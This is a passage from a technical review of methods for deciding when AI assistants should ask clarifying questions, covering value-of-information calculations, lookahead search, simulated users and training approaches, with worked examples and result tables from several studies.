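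Suppose a misread reply divides the right book's odds by 50, and each later reply doubles them. The book then needs six later replies to recover, since 2⁵ is 32 and 2⁶ is 64. If the program limited each reply to changing the odds by at most a factor of 5, three would be enough. But the program would also learn more slowly from replies it understood correctly.

CLARINET always asked the same number of questions, so these errors could only make its search worse. In a program that decides when to stop, they could also end the questioning too early, because once nearly all the probability is on the wrong book, another question seems to add almost nothing.

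A second version of the system had a language model summarize the conversation after each of the user's replies, then searched again with the summary. This version found the right book much more often. But the summaries gave too much weight to the user's first request, which was often much longer than the replies, and too little to some of what the user said later.

An assistant that makes poor use of replies gains less from asking. In an extreme case, Zhang and Choi's translation test, two versions of Llama 2 did worse after clarification. The value-of-information calculation can partly account for this problem, because the program tries each imagined reply on the same model. If the model doesn't use the reply, the new answer should be no better, and the question gets a low value. But the imagined replies are short and direct. If a real user mentions the crucial detail in passing in a long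 message, the model may fail to use it, and the program will have overestimated the question's value.

A long conversation can also narrow the range of a model's questions. In the biochemical study, the models' reasoning mentioned exploring new options in 92% of cases, yet they kept choosing experiments similar to those already in the conversation. Removing the history made them explore again. If clarifying questions follow the same pattern, later ones may keep returning to topics the user has already covered and miss the one that matters.

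### Simulated users who always cooperate

In the REVOIR tests, a language model plays the user. It receives the user's exact intent and some background, and replies in one sentence. Because the intent is always clear and never changes, asking a question will usually seem more valuable in these tests than it would be with a real person.

Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but this check covers only part of the problem because they judged only the assistant's last answer. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, so it seldom approved an answer that a person would reject. Nobody compared the simulated user's replies to clarifying questions with what people would say. The annotators were also judging on someone else's behalf, since the researchers told them what the user had meant. Even with that information, they were unanimous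 about only six of the ten conversations that all of them read, so no simulated user could have agreed with every annotator.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with an inattentive user, who replied to a fifth of the questions with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal simulation didn't include such replies, but REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when the answer ended the conversation, with both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR with the smaller model came within 0.004 of the information-gain method's correctness and asked about half as many questions. The researchers then raised the share of dismissive replies to as much as 90% for the smaller model. REVOIR and the information-gain method stayed accurate, while models that decided for themselves when to ask became visibly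 less accurate.

False replies do more damage than dismissive ones, which waste the user's time but don't mislead the model. In the Louisville example, when the model also has the option of giving both totals, a question that always gets a correct reply is worth 0.30. That falls to 0.27 if one reply in ten is dismissive, because the model then gives both totals, and to 0.20 if one reply in ten names the wrong team. REVOIR's test included no false replies, though a user who misunderstands the question could easily give one.

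REVOIR simulates only one reply per intent, so it also misses the variation in how real users with the same intent reply. Running the simulation repeatedly may not help. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions as people of various ages, incomes and political parties. When they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were the same in 57% of cases.

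Jang and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with real answers to Pew Research Center surveys. On 100 questions, the combined answers of 100 simulated people missed the real distribution by 0.46 on average. When the model instead predicted the public's answers in a single call, it missed by 0.22. Varying the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced the error of the simulated people by 21%.

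A program that estimates the value of clarifying questions could likewise ask the model what share of users with each intent would give each reply, instead of having the model play one user. The survey result suggests this would be more accurate, though an error of 0.22 still means the model put more than a fifth of the answers in the wrong place.

A simulated user that is too cooperative can also make answering at once look better than it is. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of answering depends on how much the correction reveals. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, real people left out the fact needed to fix a wrong plan far more often than an ordinary simulated user did. A program that relies on such a simulated user will expect too much from corrections, and may guess when a direct question would have revealed the missing fact.

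## When does looking only one round ahead give the wrong decision?

The comparison can give the wrong decision even with perfectly simulated users and correct rewards, because it calculates each question's value as if the model had to answer right after the reply. This *one-step lookahead* leaves out the value of any further questions.

With exact values, one-step lookahead can answer too early, but it never asks when it should answer. If asking one question and then answering beats answering now, then answering now can't be the best plan. But a series of questions may be worth asking even when no single question is, and one-step lookahead misses this. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves this result for programs that choose which calculations to run before acting, which is the same mathematical problem. The proof covers only whether to ask, so even when asking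 is right, one-step lookahead may pick a question that leaves too little for later ones to build on.

### Questions that are useful only together

Suppose a user asks which installer to download for a program. There are four, one for each combination of operating system (Windows or Mac) and processor (Intel or Arm), and each is equally likely to be the right one. The reward is 1 for naming the right installer and 0 for naming a wrong one. General instructions for choosing one get 0.6, whichever installer the user needs. The model can ask about the operating system or the processor, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1.

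| Questions asked | Chance of naming the right installer | Best answer | Expected reward | After the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | General instructions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | General instructions | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | The right installer | 1.0 | 0.8 |

After either question alone, the general instructions are still the best answer, so asking just one question doesn't raise the expected reward. A model that looks only one round ahead therefore answers immediately, with an expected reward of 0.6. Asking both questions first would have raised it to 0.8.

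Looking only one round ahead gives the wrong decision only when the general answer earns between 0.4 and 0.8. In that range, the model answers at once because the first question isn't worthwhile by itself, even though asking both questions and giving the exact answer would earn more. If the general answer earned less than 0.4, the first question would be worthwhile by itself, and the model would go on to ask both. If it earned more than 0.8, answering at once would be right.

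Looking two questions ahead gives the right decision in this case, but not if there is a third unknown fact. There would then be eight installers, and a guess after two questions would be right only half the time. A program that looked two questions ahead would still answer immediately for a reward of 0.6, although asking all three questions first would earn 0.7.

The same thing can happen with a single fact if the replies are unreliable. In the earlier Louisville example with no hedge and beliefs of 0.95 and 0.05, one reply that was right 90% of the time never changed the answer, so the question was worth nothing. Suppose the model can ask again in different words, and errors in the two replies are independent. Two replies of "women's" would lower the belief in the men's team to 0.19, and the model would switch. Hay and colleagues say the rule tends to stop too early because changing one's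 mind about an action often takes more than one step.

In this case, the model needs the second question only if the first reply is "women's", which happens 14% of the time. The plan raises the expected reward from 0.95 to 0.981 and takes 1.14 questions on average. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, the gain of 0.031 exceeds the average penalty of 0.023, so the model should ask, but with one-step lookahead it answers at once.

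### When the rule is right to stop

One-step lookahead is optimal if, whenever no question is worth asking now, none will be worth asking later, whatever the user replies. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop gathering information, calls this the *monotone case* and credits the idea to Chow and Robbins (1961).

The proof works backward from the last question. Let U(n, b) be the highest expected reward, after the cost of asking, that any plan can achieve from belief b with at most n questions. With none left, the model has to answer, so U(0, b) = V(b). Now suppose that no question is worth its cost at b or at any belief the model could reach from b, and that U(n − 1, b) = V(b) at all of these beliefs. With one more question allowed,

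U(n, b) = max{V(b), max_q [Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − c]} = max{V(b), max_q [A(q) − c]} = V(b)

The last step holds because no question has a positive net value. So extra questions never help, however many the model may ask.

With no limit on questions, the theorem also requires that a high enough limit would make almost no difference to the result. That holds here because rewards are bounded and every question has a cost. Hay and colleagues show that the best plan uses, on average, at most VPI(b)/c questions, where VPI is the value of perfect information. In the installer example, this bound is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the best plan uses two questions.

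The simplest monotone case is one where the reply to a single question settles everything that matters, so there is nothing left to ask. Another is one where the reward is a sum over separate preferences, and a reply about one gives no information about the others. If asking about milk isn't worthwhile now, learning how the user likes their eggs won't make it worthwhile. The version of REVOIR that gives each breakfast preference its own probability comes close to this case, which may be one reason looking one step ahead worked well there. Real preferences are related, though; for example, someone who avoids dairy milk probably avoids yogurt too.

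*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the condition more loosely as diminishing returns, meaning that each step improves the decision by less than the one before. But returns that diminish only on average don't guarantee that looking one round ahead gives the right decision. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a counterexample that amounts to estimating how often a rare event happens, with a small penalty for each day of observation. On average, each extra day improves the estimate by less than the day before, and no fixed number of days improves it enough to outweigh the penalty. Yet watching for one day, then continuing for another 40 only if an event occurs, is slightly better than not watching at all. An event occurs on that first day about one time in a hundred, and when it does, it suggests that events are more common than expected and leaves more uncertainty about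 how common.

A user's reply can do the same. Someone who wants a restaurant recommendation may be asked about the type of food and mention that the dinner is for forty people. Their reply makes several questions worth asking that weren't before.

### Increasing returns to information

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued that information commonly has increasing returns. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, summarize their result as showing that, in a seemingly general model, the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. Free information never has negative value, so if more of it is useful, its returns must increase at some point.

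The first Louisville example shows why. The user means the men's team with probability 0.6, and an answer giving both totals earns 0.7. The question's value depends on how often the reply names the right team:

| Replies that are right | Value of the question | Added by the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
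| 100% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A slightly informative reply leaves the answer with both totals as the best choice, so it adds nothing.

Radner and Stiglitz gave a few examples that break their assumptions and have diminishing returns. Whether returns increase also depends on the unit used to measure information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure always gives diminishing returns and another almost never does. For an assistant, the obvious unit is one question, because each question adds to the user's burden.

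Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied how to pick the best of several options with a limited number of measurements. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, an annotated list of Powell's research, describes the value of information in many such problems as an S-curve. The first few measurements may teach nothing useful, and the benefit comes only after enough effort.

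The animal game has increasing returns for most of its length. With 100 equally likely animals, n yes-or-no questions can sort them into at most 2^n groups, so the chance of a correct guess is at most 2^n in 100:

| Questions | Chance of a correct guess | Added by the last question | Average gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.04 | 0.023 |
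| 4 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.16 | 0.062 |
| 6 | 64% | 0.32 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.141 |

When each question reduces the reward by 0.05, one-step lookahead with correct values leads to an immediate guess, with an expected reward of 0.01. Asking seven ideal questions first would raise the expected reward to 0.65. Dong and colleagues' program avoided this mistake only because of the overestimates described earlier.

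To fix this, Frazier and Powell judge a series of measurements by its average gain per measurement. In the table, the average passes 0.05 at the fifth question and keeps rising, so the model should start asking. In the installer example, the average gain is 0 for one question and 0.2 for two, which is above the penalty of 0.1 per question.

They also found that someone choosing among many identical options often does better by ignoring some completely than by spreading the measurements evenly. The same can apply to clarifying questions. If a request has two unclear details, and each needs two matching replies before the answer would change, an assistant with two questions left should ask both about the same detail, because asking one about each could not change the answer.

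No general rule identifies in advance which problems have diminishing returns. In *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013) note that plausible general results about the value of information turn out to be false, so they look for diminishing returns in a restricted class of decisions.

### Judging several questions at once

The simplest remedy is to let the model put two questions in one message. "Do you have Windows or a Mac, and is the processor Intel or Arm?" raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1 in a single round, so one-step lookahead would choose it even if asking reduced the reward by 0.2. REVOIR can already do this because it allows open questions such as "What computer do you have?", which may bring the same information. Dong and colleagues' algorithm can't, because it asks one yes-or-no question at a time.

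A program can also evaluate questions in sets and still ask them one by one. Dong and colleagues' algorithm already predicts the reply to each of its five questions for every animal. To evaluate all ten pairs of questions, it would have to restate its belief after each pair's four possible combinations of yes and no, which adds 40 calls to the original 17.

Judging fixed sets of questions still misses plans that depend on the replies. In the Louisville case with unreliable replies, asking a set of two questions gains 0.031 but carries a penalty of 0.04, so it seems like a bad idea. The worthwhile plan is to ask the second question only if the first reply is surprising. To find such plans, a program has to consider what it would ask after each possible reply.

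A program doesn't have to look two steps ahead every time. As *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* points out, it can look one step ahead until that calculation favors stopping, and only then look two steps ahead. If the values are exact, the program makes the same choice between asking and answering as it would by looking two steps ahead from the start.

### Searching a tree of future questions

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks up to three questions ahead. The model starts with a list of possibilities, such as diseases, and writes several candidate questions. For each question, a language model sorts the possibilities into two groups by whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". The first model then writes follow-up questions for each group, and the process repeats to form a tree.

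Each question in the tree gets a score based on its information gain, with an extra penalty for uneven splits. With the setting plotted in the paper, an even split scores 1, while a split of 75% to 25% scores 0.36, although its information gain is 0.81 bits. The program adds up the scores along each path, weights the two replies by their probabilities, and asks whichever first question has the highest total.

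This helps the model choose which question to ask but not decide whether to ask one. In the installer example, the first question would score well because it halves the possibilities, but the calculation would not compare the 0.8 from asking both questions with the 0.6 from answering at once.

The next table shows the share of cases GPT-4 solved when it knew the list of possibilities. The first column gives its average over the two medical datasets when it asked questions without any search. The published results don't include a matching figure for the version of Twenty Questions used here.

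| Task | No search | One question ahead | Two ahead | Three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | – | 66.1% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| Medical diagnosis | 81.8% | 82.6% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Troubleshooting | 43.7% | 63.5% | 64.7% | 67.3% |

In troubleshooting, most of the gain came from scoring single questions, and looking further ahead added less than four points, whereas in medical diagnosis almost all of the gain came from looking further ahead. The medical tests allowed only five turns instead of twenty, so an early question that made the remaining ones less useful may have been harder to make up for.

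The program values a first question by averaging over the possible follow-up questions, as if it would later pick one at random. This is odd in theory, because a planner with accurate scores should assume it will pick the best one. But when Hu and colleagues tried that with GPT-4, it did worse than averaging on four datasets and equally well on the fifth. The optimizer's curse could explain this, since averaging avoids it.

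A full tree grows quickly with each extra round of lookahead. Dong and colleagues' algorithm would need 177 calls to look two questions ahead and 1,777 to look three ahead, instead of 17 for one. By the earlier count, REVOIR's 313 calls would become 7,838 for two rounds and almost 196,000 for three, unless it reused results for identical replies. Hu and colleagues stopped at three questions because of their budget. When they discarded the lower-scoring half of the questions at each step, token use fell from 9,200 to 4,700 and success fell by three to six points.

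Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, explore only part of the tree. At each turn, their program makes ten passes through it, favoring questions that have scored well so far but also trying some it has rarely visited. Each pass then follows a random path up to three levels further down and uses the result to update the scores of the questions above.

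The program keeps the tree for later conversations. When a conversation succeeds, the questions that led to the solution get a bonus for users who describe a similar problem, and the bonus is larger for questions near the start. These are the results for GPT-4o on 153 car and laptop faults:

| Method | Faults identified | Calls to write questions, per conversation | Turns in successful conversations |
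|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 43.8% | – | 14.9 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 59.5% | 41.9 | 8.1 |
| Partial search | 74.5% | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Partial search with bonuses | 72.5% | 2.9 | 10.4 |

The partial search found more faults than Uncertainty of Thoughts with about a tenth of the calls, though its successful conversations were about two turns longer. The bonuses did not improve success here, but they did with the two other models tested. Much of the reduction in calls is possible because every conversation draws on the same list of faults. An assistant that receives a new kind of request each time could reuse little of the tree. Some developers move the lookahead into training instead, so the model doesn't need to search during the conversation.

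### Why deeper search adds errors

A deeper search also depends on longer chains of simulated replies. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 played the user, and human checkers found about 93–94% of its replies accurate. If a planner's simulated replies were right 93.7% of the time and the errors were independent, a path of three replies would be fully correct 82% of the time, and a path of ten only 52%. An early wrong reply also affects the rest of the path, because the program writes the later questions for the wrong remaining possibilities.

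The optimizer's curse also builds up with each round of lookahead. A program that looks two rounds ahead picks the highest-scoring question after every imagined reply, which inflates the estimated value of each first question. Picking the highest-scoring first question then adds another overestimate.

Looking only one round ahead biases a program toward answering, while noisy estimates bias it toward asking, so the two errors partly cancel out. Searching deeper removes the bias toward answering but can increase the bias toward asking. A program with poor estimates could therefore ask more unnecessary questions when it looks three questions ahead than when it looks one ahead.

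### When the reply loses value as work goes on

So far, we have assumed that a question is worth just as much if the model asks it later. That assumption is often wrong in a long task, because an agent builds on its assumptions while it works. The agent then has to compare asking now with carrying on and perhaps asking later. Waiting has an advantage if the agent might find the missing detail in a file, or if it shares a busy supervisor with other agents.

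Gulati and colleagues propose a simple limit on what a late reply can be worth. If C(t) is the share of the work up to time t that depended on the missing detail, then

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

They expected C to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because that affects every later step, and more slowly when an input is missing, such as the location of a data source, because that affects only the steps that use it.

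To test this, they used 84 versions of tasks from three collections, each with some information removed. In separate runs, a message supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model had needed with complete instructions. The message read like an afterthought from the user, and the model couldn't ask questions. In other runs, the model received the information at the start or never. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 on one collection only.

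The earlier figures for missing goals and inputs came from one collection, the tasks that required several software tools. The other two collections gave different curves:

| When the information arrived | Code repair: goal | Code repair: input | Office work: goal | Office work: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 83% | 83% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 86% | 100% | 11% | 23% |
| 30% | 81% | 92% | 8% | 21% |
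| 50% | 67% | 79% | 10% | 25% |
| 70% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 21% |
| 90% | 71% | 75% | 12% | 21% |
| Never | 46% | 63% | 12% | 19% |

In code repair, even a very late message about the goal helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can edit code it has already written. But some of these tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes the curve look flatter than it should. The office tasks were so hard that knowing the goal from the start raised success by only eight points, so they show little about timing.

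According to the study's abstract, any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. The evidence from the tool tasks is also weak. The goal curve for these tasks uses 18 pairings of a task with a model, so the difference between 44% at the halfway point and 39% later is a single pairing. The drop below the "never" level for very late inputs is about two pairings out of 28.

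The early part of the goal curve is stronger evidence. On the tool tasks, waiting from 10% to 30% of the way through lowered success by 28 points when the goal was missing and by 10 when an input was missing. If success gives a reward of 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.05, waiting can gain the agent at most 0.05, even if it is sure to find the detail by itself. This suggests that asking early is better in both cases. Between 30% and 50%, success with a missing input didn't fall, so an agent that has already waited that long could reasonably search a little longer before asking.

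Late work is also more likely to be wasted. Gulati and colleagues looked at the actions an agent took before the message and counted those that did not appear in runs with complete instructions. On office tasks, the share of these actions rose from zero when the message came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%. This probably overstates the waste, because an agent can still learn something useful from looking in the wrong place.

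In a second experiment, three of the models could ask questions at any point. Each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. The prompt said that something critical might be missing and instructed the models to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
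| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not reported |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of the sessions, which isn't clearly too often, since every task was missing some information, though Gulati and colleagues call the model an "over-clarifier". The timing looks like the bigger problem. If these tasks resembled the tool tasks, a question about the goal more than 40% of the way through would come too late to help much. We can't confirm this from the sessions, because the timing of information about the goal made little difference on office tasks. All three companies have since released newer models, which may ask at different times.

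## Can a model be trained to make the choice itself?

The methods so far compare asking with answering while the user waits. A developer can instead make the comparison during training, on conversations with simulated users, and teach the model to prefer whichever option did better. The trained model then asks or answers without simulating anyone. Training can also give a question credit for everything that follows it, including later questions, which one-step lookahead leaves out.

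### Scoring a message by the answer it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary training discourages models from asking questions. People compare possible replies to a request, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they prefer. These people see only the model's next message, so a question looks incomplete beside a full answer, even if the answer rests on a guess.

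The method simulates the next turns of the conversation before choosing the best response. Take the request "Who is the highest paid football player?", which could be about soccer or American football. The program creates a simulated user for each recorded correct answer, and that user expects that answer. Each user replies to each candidate question, and the model then answers. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected, and a direct answer's score is the share who get it immediately. If the scores tie, the direct answer wins.

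Naming the soccer player scores one half. Asking "Soccer or American football?" scores 1 if the model knows both players. If it gets the American football player wrong, asking also scores one half, and the model learns to answer directly because asking carries a penalty so small that it matters only in a tie. This compares the value of asking first with the value of answering now, treating all intents as equally likely.

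For each training request, the program ranked six candidate questions and one direct answer, then trained the model to make the better option in each pair more likely. The table shows results on 1,960 factual questions. The F1 score is high when a system gives most of the expected answers and few others.

| Method | Requests with a question | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
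| Always answer at once | 0% | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 100% | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by the resulting answers | 100% | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Model chooses, trained by imitation only | 12–43% | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Model chooses, options ranked by the resulting answers | 56–61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by the answers they led to raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over the ordinary reward model. For the models that chose whether to ask, this ranking added 0.9 to 4.3 points over imitation.

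Still, the models that chose did much worse than those that always asked. Sending a random 56% of requests to the Llama 2 that always asks, and the rest to the version that never asks, would score about 28, compared with 24.3 for the model that chose. Perhaps learning both to ask and to answer directly made the model worse at each.

The models were slightly better than chance at choosing whether to answer or ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi counted answering directly as correct only if the request was unambiguous and the model's answer was right. By this standard, Llama 2 chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices with the same number of questions and 57.7% for a separate classifier trained to detect ambiguity. The other two models beat random choices by about 4 points.

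The classifier matched human labels of which requests were ambiguous better than the trained model did, with 59.0% against 53.7% for Llama 2 and 56.7% against 54.3% for Gemma. But F1 was lower when the classifier's predictions decided whether to ask. This makes sense if the trained model had learned to avoid questions whose replies it couldn't use.

### Putting the costs in the prompt

A model trained this way has one fixed attitude to asking. Berant and colleagues instead state two costs in the prompt, one for each question and one for each word of the final answer. The model learns to maximize

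reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. In training, α is 0, 2 or 20, and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5, so a 20-word answer covering several readings loses 2, 14 or 100 points. The model can ask one question or none, then give either a single answer or one that covers several readings, which makes four possible sequences of actions.

Training a model to imitate the highest-scoring conversations is unreliable, because a single conversation can score well by luck. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, asking a question lowers the score by 20, and the penalty for words is close to zero. Guessing scores 100 with one user and 0 with the other, an average of 50, while asking first scores 80 with both. The highest-scoring conversation is a lucky guess, so imitating it would teach the model to guess.

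Berant and colleagues therefore average each sequence's reward over many conversations and all readings of the request. For each set of costs, they pick the sequence with the highest average, then select the best conversations that follow it as training examples. They generate 192 conversations per request, about five for each combination of costs and sequence, and repeat the process three times with the updated model.

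They trained Gemma 2 9B on two datasets, the factual questions of AmbigQA and the financial questions of PACIFIC, where the assistant has a table that the user can't see. These are the average rewards over all the costs:

| Policy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, costs in prompt | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| Untrained, costs in prompt, with reasoning | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
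| Untrained, always answers at once | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Untrained, always asks first | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Trained, best sequence picked in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

The untrained model did worse when it was told the penalties and allowed to choose than when it was forced to answer at once. On AmbigQA without reasoning, it even asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. The trained model asked less often as α rose and gave multiple answers less often as β rose. It also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

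Some of the gain comes from better answers rather than better choices. On clear AmbigQA requests, the trained model's accuracy was 5.7 points higher than the untrained model's when answering immediately, and its reward was 4.6 points higher. Judging by the last row, better choices could add another 5 to 11 points, although picking the best of four noisy averages probably inflates that figure.

Other models also ignore penalties stated in a prompt. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) varied the stated penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10. A good policy would have asked when the penalty was below about 5.3 and acted alone when it was higher, but none of the models adjusted their choices to the penalty. One asked every time, and another asked between 11% and 89% of the time, depending on how the prompt described the rule.

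A developer who can't put a number on how much trouble a question causes the user can limit the number of questions instead. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains programming assistants to earn the highest reward while keeping the average number of questions per conversation below a limit. In theory, this is the same as finding the penalty per question that brings the average down to the limit. Each separate question in a message counts, so the model can't stay within the limit by packing several into one message. The limit applies to the average over the training requests, so users who send vaguer requests could get more questions than the developer intended.

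### Valuing a question by how the conversation ends

One question may be useful mainly because it leads to a better one. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, account for this in RO-PnR, a method for correcting health misinformation. The assistant can correct a false claim at once or first ask about the user's concerns. RO-PnR is meant to ask when

F − R > c × n

R is the quality of a correction now, F is the expected quality at the end of the conversation if the assistant asks, n is the number of questions so far, and c is 0.01 in the main tests. If n includes the new question, the first question has to improve quality by more than 0.01 and the third by more than 0.03. The rising threshold makes sense if people lose patience. But if every question is equally annoying, earlier ones shouldn't affect the decision, because their annoyance is already past.

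The formula uses expected quality, but in the training data a question's score came from the best continuation the program sampled. This favors asking, because of the optimizer's curse described earlier. If the scores of five continuations differ only by random variation of 0.05, the best one will be about 0.06 above the average, which is several times the penalty for a question.

Song and colleagues trained three small models and tested each on three sets of misleading posts. GPT-4o mini played users who varied in health literacy and in how firmly they held the false belief. A model judge scored how well the correction suited the user, and "utility" is this score minus a small penalty for questions. In eight of the nine combinations, RO-PnR beat its best rival by 0.01 to 0.03. In the ninth, PUBHEALTH with Gemma, a confidence rule did slightly better with little more than half the turns:

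| Gemma tested on | Method | Utility | Turns | Corrections with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterHealth | Confidence rule | 0.71 | 1.85 | 2% |
| CounterHealth | RO-PnR | 0.72 | 3.59 | 9% |
| MisinfoCorrect | Confidence rule | 0.62 | 1.35 | 2% |
| MisinfoCorrect | RO-PnR | 0.73 | 3.55 | 8% |
| PUBHEALTH | Confidence rule | 0.74 | 2.03 | 6% |
| PUBHEALTH | RO-PnR | 0.73 | 3.57 | 14% |

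Asking questions barely lowers the utility figures, since even five-turn conversations lose only about 0.01. The figures also exclude factual errors. For Gemma, this omission matters more than the differences in utility, because RO-PnR's corrections contained errors at least twice as often as the confidence rule's. A Gemma model trained only by imitation had an error rate of about 8–9%, so the fine-tuning may explain the errors more than the decision rule does. With Llama, RO-PnR made fewer errors than the confidence rule on all three sets.

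Looking ahead to the end of the conversation seems to help. When Song and colleagues rewarded questions only for the improvement at the next turn, the model stopped after 2 turns instead of 3.6, and utility fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Removing the penalty for questions raised the number of turns to 5.8 and lowered quality from 0.72 to 0.51. If questions were valued correctly, removing the penalty couldn't lower quality on average, so either the training scores overrated questions or the model used the replies poorly.

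Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, average over continuations instead of taking the best. They start from complete requests sent to a commercial assistant and remove some of the information. A language model that knows what is missing proposes questions, a simulated user replies, and the program repeats this to build a map of possible conversations. Two paths that uncover the same details lead to the same point on the map. To value a question, the program samples K paths that continue from it and calculates

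lookahead value = (1/K) Σ_k (F_k − λ L_k)

F_k is how well the final answer on path k covers the details of the original request, L_k is the length of the path in questions, and λ is the penalty per question. If one sampled path scores 0.9 after two more questions, another scores 0.7 after one, and the penalty is 0.05, the lookahead value is (0.80 + 0.65)/2 = 0.725. Averaging avoids rewarding a lucky path, but it can undervalue a question if the trained model would choose better follow-ups than the sampled ones.

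The program also adds a bonus for each detail that the question uncovers immediately, up to a cap. Removing the lookahead value lowered the score for the final answer from 0.64 to 0.58 when only the purpose of the request was unclear, and from 0.67 to 0.60 when details were missing too. Removing the bonus instead lowered these scores to 0.60 and 0.66.

This reward compares questions with one another. During the construction of the map, a separate language model judges when there is enough information to answer, so the choice between asking and answering doesn't come from comparing their expected rewards. The table shows how often each method asked a question, followed by the score of its final answers:

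| Method | Unclear purpose | Unclear purpose and missing details | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 1.6%, 0.49 | 2.0%, 0.38 | 1.6%, 0.58 |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4%, 0.52 | 47.2%, 0.50 | 42.8%, 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8%, 0.50 | 62.4%, 0.49 | 56.4%, 0.48 |
| Imitation of the best paths | 82.0%, 0.60 | 85.6%, 0.63 | 6.4%, 0.71 |
| Trained with lookahead | 88.4%, 0.64 | 91.2%, 0.67 | 5.2%, 0.74 |

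Training taught the model to distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones, which neither the prompt nor the search method did. Imitation produced most of the improvement. Scores also rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything, so it must have learned to write answers that cover more of the requested details. Better answers could explain the whole 0.15 gain on requests with an unclear purpose, but not all of the 0.29 gain on requests that were also missing details.

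A model also may not need to ask every time the purpose of a request is unclear. One such request reads "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." Most people would take this as a request for a summary, which it originally was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about only 8.8% of the requests in this group and still scored 0.60, close to the trained model's 0.64. When details were missing as well, Sonnet scored 0.52 and the trained model 0.67, so there was more to gain from asking.

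### Rewarding what the reply adds

When a conversation has a good ending, the final score doesn't show which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this in CIGAsk by giving each question its own reward, based on how much the reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

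If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The program limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is 0.33. A question gets no reward if the reply gives the model information about the user without making the correct answer more likely, which avoids the main objection to ordinary information gain.

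The logarithm can still be a poor measure of how useful a reply is. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.05 earns 0.48, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 earns only 0.21, even though the model will probably still answer wrongly after the first increase and is certain to answer correctly after the second.

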